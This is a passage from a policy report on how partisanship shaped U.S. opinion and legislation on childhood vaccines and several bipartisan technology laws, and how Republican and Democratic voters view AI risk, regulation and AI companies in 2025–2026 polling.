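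National polls show a much larger change after 2019. That year, 79 percent of Republicans and 86 percent of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that healthy children should have to be vaccinated to attend public school. By 2023 the Republican figure fell to 57 percent while the Democratic figure hardly moved, so the party gap grew from 7 points to 28. In late 2025 only about half of Republicans supported the requirement. KFF, a health policy research group, found that the share of Republicans who thought parents should be able to refuse vaccines for their schoolchildren, even if that put others at risk, rose from 20 percent in 2019 to 44 percent at the end of 2022.

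These questions are about compulsion, but the resentment of mandates that many Republicans developed during the pandemic cannot fully explain the change. Republican support also fell on a Gallup question that doesn't mention requirements. The share of Republicans who said it was "extremely important" for parents to have their children vaccinated fell by about half between 2019 and 2024, to roughly a quarter. Democrats' views again barely changed. Almost all of the movement on childhood vaccines was among Republicans, whereas on climate change both parties' supporters moved, in opposite directions.

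The timing suggests that the pandemic probably caused the loss of support. The HPV dispute was about one vaccine that most adults would never be asked to take, but during the pandemic nearly every adult had to decide whether to get a COVID-19 shot, often under pressure from an employer or the government.

### Can a party's own leaders bring its supporters back?

If cues from leaders helped create the divide, endorsements from a party's own leaders might narrow it. Pink and colleagues (2021) tested this in a survey experiment with 1,480 Republicans. Some saw endorsements of the COVID-19 vaccine by prominent Republicans, including a video of Trump. Others saw endorsements by Democrats, including a video of Biden, and a control group saw none. Among unvaccinated participants, intentions to get the shot were 7 percent higher after the Republican endorsement than after the Democratic one, and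 5.7 percent higher than in the control group. The Democratic endorsement made Republicans less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated, a backlash like the one Merkley and Stecula describe on climate change.

That experiment measured people's intentions just after they had watched a video, and many may never have acted on them. Larsen and colleagues measured actual vaccinations. They cut news clips of Trump recommending the vaccine into a 27-second advertisement and spent almost $100,000 showing it on YouTube in October 2021. They showed it in 1,083 counties, chosen randomly from 2,168 where no more than half of residents were fully vaccinated. It appeared 11.6 million times, to about 6 million people. YouTube's software placed it most often on the Fox News channel, so it probably reached a largely Republican audience.

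The average county with the advertisement recorded 103 more first doses than it otherwise would have. Over the 1,014 counties with usable data, the total was about 104,000 doses, or roughly one for every dollar spent. However, this estimate is very uncertain. The standard error was 79 doses, so a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 52 fewer doses per county to 257 more. The result was significant only at the 10 percent level, in a test that assumed the advertisement could not reduce vaccinations. It was not significant even at that level when the researchers measured vaccination rates and gave larger counties more weight. They also decided to adjust for county population only after the campaign had ended.

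The estimate also looks too high compared with most research on advertising, which finds effects close to zero. It implies that about one viewer in 58 got vaccinated because of a short advertisement that people watched to the end only 12 percent of the time. The experiment didn't test a different advertisement, such as one with a doctor, so even a real effect might not have come from Trump's endorsement. The advertisement seemed to work best where Trump's support was strong but not overwhelming. In the most pro-Trump counties, neighbors who opposed the vaccine may have influenced people more than a video did.

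A smaller study by Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, did include a rival message. Unvaccinated Trump voters saw either Trump's endorsement or facts from a public health expert. Those who saw the endorsement were 85 percent more likely than the control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" about getting vaccinated, but the whole experiment had only 387 participants.

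Baxter-King and colleagues are more pessimistic about endorsements. When they repeated their experiment in spring 2021 with people who were still unvaccinated, no endorser clearly helped, and Biden and Barack Obama each lowered intentions to get vaccinated by about 10 points. Plain information did better. For example, telling people about an expected winter surge and the protection that boosters offered raised intentions to get a booster by more than 8 points, about equally in both parties. An equal rise is good for public health but doesn't narrow the gap between the parties. A trusted Republican speaking to Republicans might narrow it, though there is little evidence of a lasting effect on behavior.

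### Washington and the states in 2025 and 2026

After Trump returned to office, the dispute reached the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside experts whose advice to the CDC sets the national childhood vaccine schedule. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all its members and appointed his own. In September the new panel recommended against giving children under four the combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on the hepatitis B vaccine (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*).

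The committee took up hepatitis B again late in 2025. It stopped recommending that every newborn get the vaccine before leaving the hospital and instead advised parents and doctors to decide case by case. *Decrease in hepatitis B newborn vaccination could lead to disease resurgence* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that a federal judge suspended the change in March 2026 and restored the old recommendation while the lawsuit continued. The ruling also blocked Kennedy's appointees from serving. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that a government lawyer told an appeals court in October that the committee could not meet because of the ruling.

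On August 10, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on childhood vaccines, and the White House proposed cutting the number of recommended vaccinations from 17 to 11 (Schwartz, 2026, *Trump signs order to limit childhood vaccinations*). The order also calls for splitting up the measles, mumps and rubella shot and pressures states to weaken their own requirements, according to *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026).

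States decide which vaccines schoolchildren must get, and they had begun to divide by party before the order. In September 2025, Florida's surgeon general, with the support of its Republican governor, announced a plan to end all of the state's school vaccine requirements. The same month, California, Oregon and Washington, all with Democratic governors, formed an alliance to issue vaccine advice independently of the CDC.

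### What is left of Kahan's comparison

The hepatitis B vaccine's quiet route to adoption seems to have kept it out of politics for about three decades. That was a real achievement, but a federal committee has now fought over the vaccine.

Health boards could add a vaccine without a vote in the legislature because nobody with power over them wanted a fight. While that lasted, the weakness of this route was hard to see. Kahan and Landrum quote a Connecticut law that bases the state's standard on the schedules of the federal committee and two doctors' associations. Laws like this turn expert advice directly into state policy, but they also give whoever appoints the experts influence over that policy. A public vote in the legislature is riskier at the start, but its result is harder to undo. Florida's health department could drop its hepatitis B requirement by changing a rule, while only the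 legislature could change the requirements for measles and polio, which were in a statute.

Kahan's emphasis on trust in family doctors applies less well to the people who most needed persuading. Larsen and colleagues asked unvaccinated Republicans whose advice on the COVID-19 vaccine they trusted a great deal. In spring 2021, 35 percent named their own doctor and 39 percent named Trump. By late summer, 23 percent named their doctor and 40 percent named Trump. The share naming their doctor fell partly because people who trusted their doctors had gotten vaccinated and left the group.

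Vaccination rates sometimes change without a prior change in what leaders say. *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling* (Masters, 2026) discusses the records of 1.34 million infants, which show that newborn vaccination began to fall in mid-2023, more than two years before the committee's vote. In 2022, about 80 percent of newborns got the shot within a day of birth. In the first half of 2026, about two-thirds got it at birth. The records do not include the parents' party, so we can't tell from them whether the decline was a late effect of the pandemic's partisan fight or a broader loss of trust.

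Republicans and Democrats still agree more about the value of the vaccines than about requiring them. In Pew's 2023 survey, 88 percent of adults said the benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine outweighed its risks, the same share as in 2019. Even if everyone who disagreed was a Republican, a large majority of Republicans must have agreed. Many of them no longer think the state should require other parents to vaccinate their children.

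## Technology laws that both parties supported, and the conditions they shared

While Republicans and Democrats grew further apart on climate change and vaccines, Congress kept approving other technology measures almost unanimously. Four examples are the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, a 2008 ban on genetic discrimination, a 2016 overhaul of chemical regulation, and the 2025 Take It Down Act on intimate images. All four restricted what companies could do, so someone had a reason to oppose each of them.

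### The ozone treaty

Refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans once relied on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap gases that seemed harmless. In the 1970s scientists found evidence that CFCs were destroying the atmosphere's ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet radiation. A report in *Nature* in May 1985 described a large hole in that layer. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024) recounts that formal negotiations began in December 1986 and that dozens of countries met to sign the Montreal Protocol nine months later. The treaty committed industrial countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century.

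DuPont and other manufacturers stood to lose a profitable product and had resisted regulation for years. In 1986 their trade association supported international limits. DuPont was well placed to develop substitutes, and a treaty would bind its foreign competitors, which an American law could not.

President Ronald Reagan disliked regulation, and his administration was split over the controls. His interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses instead, but the Council of Economic Advisers calculated that preventing skin cancers was worth far more than the controls would cost. Declassified records show that the council influenced the cabinet's negotiations more than earlier accounts indicated, and that Reagan gave handwritten guidance on the treaty talks.

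The Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 on March 14, 1988, according to the roll-call database Voteview. Reagan signed the ratification three weeks later and stressed in his statement that American action alone was not enough (Reagan Library, 1988). The treaty would take effect only if at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, ratified it.

The Montreal Protocol has lasted the longest of the four policies. Governments later tightened it into a complete phase-out of CFCs, and in 2020 the Trump administration still said the treaty had had thirty years of support from both parties. In 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment, which extends the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, the climate-warming gases that replaced CFCs. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *US ratifies global phase-out of HFCs* lists the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the National Association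 of Manufacturers and the Natural Resources Defense Council among the amendment's supporters. But support from both parties had weakened once the treaty was about climate as well as ozone, and the vote was 69 to 27, with all 27 opponents Republicans.

### Genetic discrimination

By the mid-1990s, doctors could test healthy people for some inherited risks of disease, and patients worried that they could lose a job or health insurance because of a bad result. Documented cases were rare. In the best-known case, the railroad Burlington Northern Santa Fe secretly tested injured workers' blood for a genetic trait and stopped after the government sued in 2001.

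The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bars health insurers from denying coverage or raising premiums because of a genetic predisposition, and bars employers from using genetic information in hiring, firing or promotion, according to Scientific American's *Congress Passes Bill Barring Genetic Discrimination*. Employers' groups resisted for years, but the insurance industry supported the final bill, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Bush Signs Genetic Testing Bill* (2008). President George W. Bush said the law worked "without undermining the basic premise of the insurance industry." The law also left out life, disability and long-term-care insurance, where companies had the most to fear from customers who knew more about their own risks than the insurer did.

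The law took more than a dozen years to pass after the first bill, even though the final votes were nearly unanimous. I.M. Matters' *Genomics victory marks end of government service for its main proponent* (2008) reports that the Senate passed versions by wide margins for several years while the House never voted. The House then passed a bill by 420 to 3, but one senator, Oklahoma Republican Tom Coburn, blocked it for a year. After negotiations, the Senate passed it unanimously and the House passed it by 414 to 1, with Ron Paul of Texas opposed. Bush signed it on May 21, 2008.

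The law is still in force, though it faced a challenge in 2017. A House committee voted 22 to 17, along party lines, for a bill that would have let employers penalize workers who withheld genetic information from wellness programs, but the bill never became law.

### Chemical safety

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) so little power over chemicals already on the market that a court overturned most of the agency's asbestos ban in 1991. Manufacturers tolerated the weak federal law until states began writing stricter ones, and by the 2010s they wanted a single national standard. The Iowa Association of Business and Industry's *Federal Spotlight* praised the 2016 reform for overriding a "patchwork" of state rules and protecting confidential business information.

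Tom Udall, a Democrat from New Mexico, worked closely with the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobby, to word a toxic-chemicals bill that a Republican Congress would accept. India Environment Portal's *Senate Approves Update of Toxic-Chemical Regulations*, a reposted news report, says the EPA was to examine about 20 chemicals at a time, with up to seven years for each, out of a backlog of 64,000. If each review took seven years, the whole list would take more than 22,000 years. The agency would start with the chemicals of most concern, but the slow pace shows how little the bill required of industry at any one time. Environmental groups had wanted more testing.

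Udall and a Republican, David Vitter of Louisiana, introduced the bill in March 2015. After amendments, it cleared a Senate committee by 15 to 5, with four additional Democrats joining all of the committee's Republicans, according to *Legislative history of chemicals policy reform* by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a large environmental group. The House passed the final version by 403 to 12 in May 2016 (Keller and Heckman, *House Passes TSCA Reform H.R. 2576*, 2016), and the Senate passed it by voice vote on June 7. According to Steptoe's *Senate Passes TSCA Reform Bill*, President Barack Obama stated strong support for the bill but called it imperfect. EDF (2016) and the American Chemistry Council (*Congress Passes Historic Legislation To Modernize TSCA*, 2016) both celebrated the bill's passage on the day of the Senate vote.

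The statute has survived three changes of party in the White House, but how strictly the EPA applies it depends on who is president. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration each wrote its own rules for evaluating a chemical's risks. In 2024 the EPA used the law to ban the only type of asbestos still imported into the country.

The main compromise in this law was federal regulation in return for preemption, meaning that federal rules override state ones. Preemption is also central to the dispute over AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have frozen state AI laws without setting a federal safety standard in return.

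### Intimate images

The Take It Down Act began after someone used AI to make a sexual image of a 14-year-old girl, Elliston Berry, and Snapchat refused for nearly a year to remove it. Fortune (2025) reports that she and her mother took the matter to Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, who sponsored the bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The act makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request, according to CBS News' *House passes "Take it Down Act"*.

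Most of the large platforms supported the law, even though the new duty fell on them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk* lists Meta, Google, Snap, TikTok and X among more than 120 supporting organizations. Complying required little new work, since they already had systems for removing banned images, and few companies would want to publicly defend leaving such images up. TIME (2025) reported supporters ranging from the conservative American Principles Project to the progressive group Public Citizen. Some civil liberties groups objected that people could abuse the removal rule to take down lawful speech.

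The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act twice. House Republican leaders never brought it to a vote after it first passed in 2024. In 2025 Melania Trump lobbied for it on Capitol Hill, and the president promoted it in an address to Congress. Deseret News (2025) gives the Trumps much of the credit for the 409 to 2 House vote that followed. The Heritage Foundation's *The Blueprint to Passing AI and Social Media Regulations* also credits the White House, along with sponsors in both chambers and support from the technology companies. Trump signed the act on May 19, 2025. Leodex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law* reports a first conviction in April 2026, but the law has not yet been in force under a different president.

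### Stem cells and gene splicing

Two other disputes over biology turned out differently. Scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. The cells can grow into any tissue in the body, which raised hopes of treating Parkinson's disease and diabetes. But obtaining them meant destroying embryos a few days old. In August 2001 Bush limited federal funding to research on cells that scientists had already extracted.

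The House voted 238 to 194 in 2005 to lift the limit, with 50 Republicans joining nearly all the Democrats. The Senate agreed by 63 to 37 in 2006. Bush vetoed the bill, the first veto of his presidency, and vetoed a second bill in 2007. Obama removed the limit by executive order in March 2009.

The stem cell bills had many of the same advantages as the laws that succeeded. Biotechnology companies and patients' groups wanted them. Mike Castle, a Republican, and Diana DeGette, a Democrat, sponsored them in the House. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican who opposed abortion, supported them. But the question of what an embryo is owed was already part of the abortion dispute, and voters had been sorting by party over abortion for more than a decade. The stem cell issue was also useful in campaigns, and Ronald Reagan's son Ron spoke about it at the 2004 Democratic convention. Bush later signed the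 genetic discrimination act, so he was not simply hostile to regulating or funding new biology.

Recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, dates from the early 1970s. Some biologists feared that an altered bacterium could escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that laboratories should match their precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of biomedical research, turned this principle into guidelines for the laboratories it paid for.

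Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject, but none became law. Scientists lobbied against them, and the fears faded as experiments continued without causing harm. The guidelines achieved most of what a statute would have, partly because researchers who ignored them could lose their grants. That threat would be much weaker against AI companies, which raise their money privately and compete to release products.

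The dispute also produced an early experiment in citizen deliberation. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some gene-splicing work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, none of them specialists, to study the risks. After hearing scientists on both sides for months, the panel recommended letting the research proceed with somewhat stricter safeguards than the federal ones, and the city council made this local law in 1977. Ordinary people reached a workable decision on a technical risk that experts disagreed about, although the panel was not a random sample of residents and the dispute was not between parties.

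### How often Congress agrees

Near-unanimous votes on important subjects are more common than the news suggests. In *Non-Party Government*, Curry and Lee (2019) examined the votes on laws enacted between 1973 and 2016. On average, two-thirds of the minority party in the House supported landmark laws, the ones that the political scientist David Mayhew considered most important. A majority of the minority party opposed 32 percent of these laws in the House and 19 percent in the Senate. They found little sign that lawmaking had become more partisan, although the parties had moved far apart on other votes.

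These figures cover only bills that became law, so they are of little use in estimating an AI safety bill's chances of passing. The study also tracked 254 priorities of majority parties between 1985 and 2016. The majority got nothing it wanted on 49 percent of them, and in only 10 cases it got most of what it wanted over the objections of the other party's members and leaders. A bill therefore almost always needs support from both parties to become law, and many fail because they never get it.

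Curry and Lee (2026), in *Congress as Problem Solver*, extended the data through 2024 and looked at how the successful priorities became law. In 54 percent of cases the majority started with a partisan proposal and then backed down on its most contentious parts. In 33 percent it sought broad support from the start, and in only 14 percent did it pass the bill without significant concessions.

Negotiators can reach agreement in two main ways, and the four technology measures include examples of both. They can add something for each side, as Congress did in the $2.2 trillion pandemic relief act of 2020 and in the chemicals law. They can also narrow the bill. In 2022, senators reached agreement on fixing the rules for counting presidential electoral votes, a highly divisive subject after January 6, 2021, by leaving out all other election reforms. The genetics act likewise left out the kinds of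 insurance that would have provoked the most resistance.

Laws that one party passes alone are more likely to be undone. Democrats created tax credits for clean energy in 2022 without Republican votes, and Republicans began ending many of them three years later. Other one-party laws have lasted, including the Affordable Care Act.

Individual members also seem to benefit from working across party lines. Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2022), in *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking*, found that members who attracted a larger share of their cosponsors from the other party got more of their bills enacted. Some of this may be because less controversial bills attract cosponsors and pass more easily.

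### What a president's support does

Frances Lee, co-author of the Curry and Lee studies, has also found that presidents tend to divide the parties on the causes they champion. Her article *Dividers, not uniters* (2008) shows that in Senate votes from 1981 to 2004, the parties were further apart on items from the president's agenda, even after accounting for the subject of the vote and other influences on partisanship. A president's success helps the president's party, so members of the other party gain little by contributing to it and may be hurt politically. Presidents might instead be choosing subjects that already divide the parties, a possibility Lee examines in an appendix to her book *Beyond Ideology*.

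The effect was largest where the parties had no settled positions. Dreier (2016), writing for the Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration, reports that in Lee's data presidential involvement increased partisanship most on space, science and technology. The parties had already taken sides on the economy and social issues, so members learned little from a president's endorsement. AI safety is more like space, science and technology in this respect, which makes it vulnerable to becoming partisan if a president claims it as a personal cause.

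Reagan and Trump nevertheless both championed measures that no Democrat voted against. Most Democrats already favored these measures, and resistance was more likely from the president's own side, in Reagan's cabinet and among the House Republican leaders who had let the images bill die in 2024. A president's endorsement can help by winning over reluctant members of the same party, but it could do harm if the undecided votes were in the other party. Obama's supportive but modest role in the chemicals law, which a Republican Congress had to pass, fits this pattern.

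### Does low publicity help?

Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias, writing in the newsletter Slow Boring in 2021, argue that Congress agrees on many bills because the public isn't watching, a pattern they call "Secret Congress." Helping to pass a famous bill gives the president a victory, while hardly anyone notices a vote for an obscure one. Their examples include a 2015 rewrite of federal education policy, a ban on plastic microbeads in cosmetics, and legislation that invested $35 billion in clean energy research and cut hydrofluorocarbons. They advise advocates to work quietly with interested members of both parties and avoid public campaigns.

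Bills with broad support do tend to be obscure, but the agreement probably causes some of the obscurity, because conflict attracts reporters. Political scientist Mary Layton Atkinson, interviewed by Grossmann in *How media coverage of Congress limits policymaking*, found that important laws that pass by slim majorities get five times more news coverage than those with broad support.

Coverage can also reduce support for a bill. In two experiments, Atkinson gave people the same description of an education bill and of the parties' disagreements about it. Some read that the debate was a partisan brawl, others that lawmakers were working toward a compromise. Many of those who read about a brawl turned against the bill even if they liked what it would do. The fighting seems to have put them off, which is a reason to worry more about how reporters cover a bill than about how much they cover it.

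Jochim (2012) argues in *The Making of Partisan Issues* that public attention can push the parties together. Jochim followed 18 issues in Congress from 1975 to 2004 and found that many went in and out of partisan conflict. When voters pay attention to an issue and trust one party much more on it, the other party has a reason to compromise. Republicans had campaigned against a federal role in schools in the 1990s, but they helped pass a large expansion of that role in 2001, when education was prominent and they had a poor reputation on it. Attention did not have this effect on health care in 1994. By then an advertising campaign had weakened public support for President Bill Clinton's plan, and Republicans could safely oppose it.

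Both obscure and well-publicized measures have won support from both parties. Most voters probably never heard of the genetics and chemicals bills, but the ozone hole was front-page news, and the first lady promoted the images bill. Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* adds the 2021 infrastructure law, which attracted heavy coverage and still passed the Senate with votes from both parties. But one senator could hold up the genetics bill for a year, and House leaders could ignore the images bill, partly because few voters would have noticed. For AI safety, the greater danger is probably publicity that presents it as one party's project. Publicity about a specific harm may help if the bill has sponsors from both parties.

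### Comparing the cases

The table compares the six cases on six conditions that might explain agreement. "Leaders" includes prominent sponsors as well as party leaders. An issue has low electoral value if neither party expects to win many votes by fighting over it. Several entries are judgment calls.

| Case | Industry divided or in favor | Remedy with limited cost | No clash with party identity | Visible harm | Leaders of both parties involved early | Low electoral value |
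|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Genetic discrimination, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical safety, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| *Contrast:* embryonic stem cells | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes | No |
| *Contrast:* recombinant DNA | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

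All four successes had industry support, an affordable remedy and early sponsors in both parties. The stem cell bills had them too, so those three conditions together are not enough. Visible harm seems to help but may not be essential. The ozone hole was visible, but most of the skin cancers the treaty was meant to prevent were only predicted, and fear of genetic discrimination was more common than observed cases. That is mildly encouraging for AI safety, where many of the gravest harms are also predictions.

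The stem cell case differed from the successes in party identity and electoral value. These conditions are also the most at risk of circular reasoning, because it is much easier after the votes than before them to say that an issue did not touch either party's identity. The chemicals law passed in 2016 even though environmental regulation had divided the parties for decades.

Six hand-picked cases cannot establish causes. Four were chosen because they succeeded, and a fair test would also need a sample of bills that met the same conditions but failed. There are as many conditions as cases, and several conditions usually occur together, so it is impossible to tell which ones mattered. Industry support, for instance, may result from the limited cost.

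Another reason for caution is that two of the bills stalled while meeting several of the conditions. The genetics bill had sponsors in both parties, a modest cost and little electoral value for most of the years in which the House refused to vote on it. The images bill met nearly all the conditions in 2024, when it failed, and in 2025, when it passed. The difference in 2025 was that the White House backed the bill and House leaders scheduled a vote.

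## How Republican and Democratic voters see AI risk

Republican and Democratic voters differ far more on some questions about AI than on others. A person can worry about AI, want the government to regulate it, distrust the companies that build it, and still oppose slowing down if China might take the lead. Surveys have measured all four kinds of opinion.

### General concern

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that nearly equal shares of Republicans (50 percent) and Democrats (51 percent) were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In earlier years, Republicans had been more worried than Democrats.

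By the fall of 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans were. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans in that survey thought the technology was developing too quickly. Polls that asked other questions found smaller gaps in the same direction. In an October poll by Navigator Research, a progressive group, 46 percent of Democrats and 34 percent of Republicans felt more anxious than hopeful about AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years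 to be negative (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Wording probably explains much of the difference between the 22-point gap in the AP-NORC poll and Pew's 1-point gap, so comparing the two would overstate how far the parties have moved apart. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Donald Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development. A Republican who answers "too fast" is therefore disagreeing with the president, while one who admits to feeling anxious is not. When Annenberg used the same wording in the spring and summer, the gap went from 7 points to 5.

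Republican and Democratic voters are closest on the fear most central to AI safety, which is losing control of AI. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and Labow found similar shares in both parties. Voters in both parties also agreed about protecting workers. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and on competing with countries like China, while Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental harm.

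People who are concerned about AI fear very different things. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents doing so on their own. A Minnesota truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC poll mentioned the film *Terminator*, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

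### Support for regulation

Majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI, but the party gap varies widely between polls. The table includes Navigator's October poll and its earlier one, as described in *Views of AI and data centers* (Cousens, Smith and Russell, 2025). It also includes both of Annenberg's 2026 surveys and a poll from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors stronger oversight of AI.

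| Position | Poll | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There should be more regulation of AI | Cousens and colleagues | December 2025 | 63 | 59 | 4 points |
| There should be more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | October 2026 | 74 | 61 | 13 points |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 77 | 53 | 24 points |
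| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 80 | 58 | 22 points |
| Mandatory safety standards are better than no regulation | AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | 82 | 77 | 5 points |
| A formal government review should come before release | AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | 64 | 66 | 2 points |

Navigator's figures suggest that the parties are starting to separate. Support rose by 11 points among Democrats and by 2 among Republicans, so the gap grew by 9 points. If each poll included about 400 supporters of each party, chance alone could change the gap by about that much from one poll to the next. The rise among Democrats is too large to put down to chance, but it is less certain that the gap has widened.

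Annenberg's surveys are a better test of change because 1,241 of the 1,320 adults in the summer survey had also answered in the spring. Between the two surveys, the share of Republicans who said the government had done too little rose by 5 points, and the party gap narrowed slightly. But the interviews ended on July 19, before executives at the leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September and Trump rejected the idea. Both sets of polls could be right if the gap began to widen after July. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also shows support for regulation rising, from 61 percent of likely voters in March to 64 percent in September, but those figures combine voters of all parties. The evidence for a growing party gap on regulation therefore comes from a single pair of polls.

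The gap Annenberg found between Republicans and Democrats in the spring was six times as large as the one Navigator had found a few months earlier, likely because the two polls asked different questions. Navigator asked only whether there should be more regulation. Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done, so a Republican who said "too little" was criticizing a government led by Trump. Republicans and Democrats seem to disagree more about the government's record than about what it should do next.

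The gaps on specific proposals are smaller still, and neither party is consistently more supportive. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of export controls on AI (72 to 61 percent) and of government testing for national security risks (65 to 56). Democrats were more supportive of standards led by the government rather than by companies (67 to 61) and of coordinating standards with allies (55 to 49). Only 20 percent of Republicans and 16 percent of Democrats favored preemption, which would bar states from regulating AI. Most of the proposals meet the standard of a gap below 10 points and majorities in both parties, but a single poll by an interested sponsor is weak evidence that they will keep meeting it.

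Opinion can also change quickly without dividing voters by party. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans. In September, UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans opposed. People's reasons had little to do with AI safety. The most common were the environment and natural resources (28 percent) and land use and local disruption (15 percent), while 13 percent mentioned a general distrust of AI and the industry. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to keep an AI issue from becoming partisan, but it may not apply to AI safety. Neighbors of either party can see the harm a data center does, while most people will know the risks of an advanced model only from what others tell them.

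### AI companies and Trump

Voters have divided faster over some AI companies than over AI rules. The Axios Harris Poll 100 rates the reputations of the most visible American brands. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. These gaps are differences in average scores, so they can't be compared directly with gaps in the share of people who support a policy.

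Anthropic's partisan gap in 2026 was only 1 point, although it builds much the same kind of product as OpenAI. One likely reason is that people judge AI companies partly by how close they seem to Trump. If Republicans had simply warmed to AI while Democrats cooled on it, the two companies should have similar gaps. Axios suggests that Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have reassured some Republicans, and Anthropic had publicly clashed with his administration. Yet that clash apparently did little to turn Republicans against Anthropic, perhaps because few of them had heard about it or because they sided with the company.

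In the Quinnipiac survey, 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, and only 3 percent had a lot, so trust is unlikely to be high among either party's voters.

AP-NORC found that 67 percent of adults disapprove of how Trump handles AI and 31 percent approve. In the UMass Poll, 57 percent said he had handled it poorly, up 7 points from March, and 23 percent said he had handled it well.

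In a survey reported in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap is much larger than any gap on AI policy itself, but it was the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. In each party, 22 percent said Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, compared with 6 or 7 percent on immigration. Most of the 65-point gap surely reflects feelings about the two candidates, since half of the same Republicans thought the government was doing too little.

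### Which party voters trust on AI

Polls in September 2026 disagreed about which party had the advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans led by 2 points in a New York Times/Siena poll, and that AI was the only issue on which they led. A week later, Rasmussen Reports gave Democrats "a significant advantage," and at the end of the month Democrats led by 13 points in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026).

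| Poll | Published | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, both or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | December 2025 | 23 | 25 | 52 |
| New York Times/Siena | September 15, 2026 | 40 | 42 | 18 |
| Quinnipiac | September 29, 2026 | 42 | 29 | 29 |
| AP-NORC | October 8, 2026 | 23 | 21 | 56 |

The New York Times/Siena and Quinnipiac polls differed by 15 points on AI but nearly agreed on other subjects. Democrats led on the economy by 7 points in the Times/Siena poll and by 6 in Quinnipiac's, and on immigration by 7 and 3. If Quinnipiac had simply interviewed more Democrats, the polls would probably have differed more on those subjects too. Chance is not a good explanation either, because with about 1,000 voters in each poll it would rarely produce a difference of more than about 8 points.

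Opinion may have shifted during the two weeks between the polls, when AI was constantly in the news. Rasmussen's poll, conducted from September 16 to 20, would fit that explanation. Its polls often favor Republicans, so a lean toward Democrats probably didn't cause its result. The AP-NORC poll, conducted from September 24 to 28, fits less well because it found the parties almost tied.

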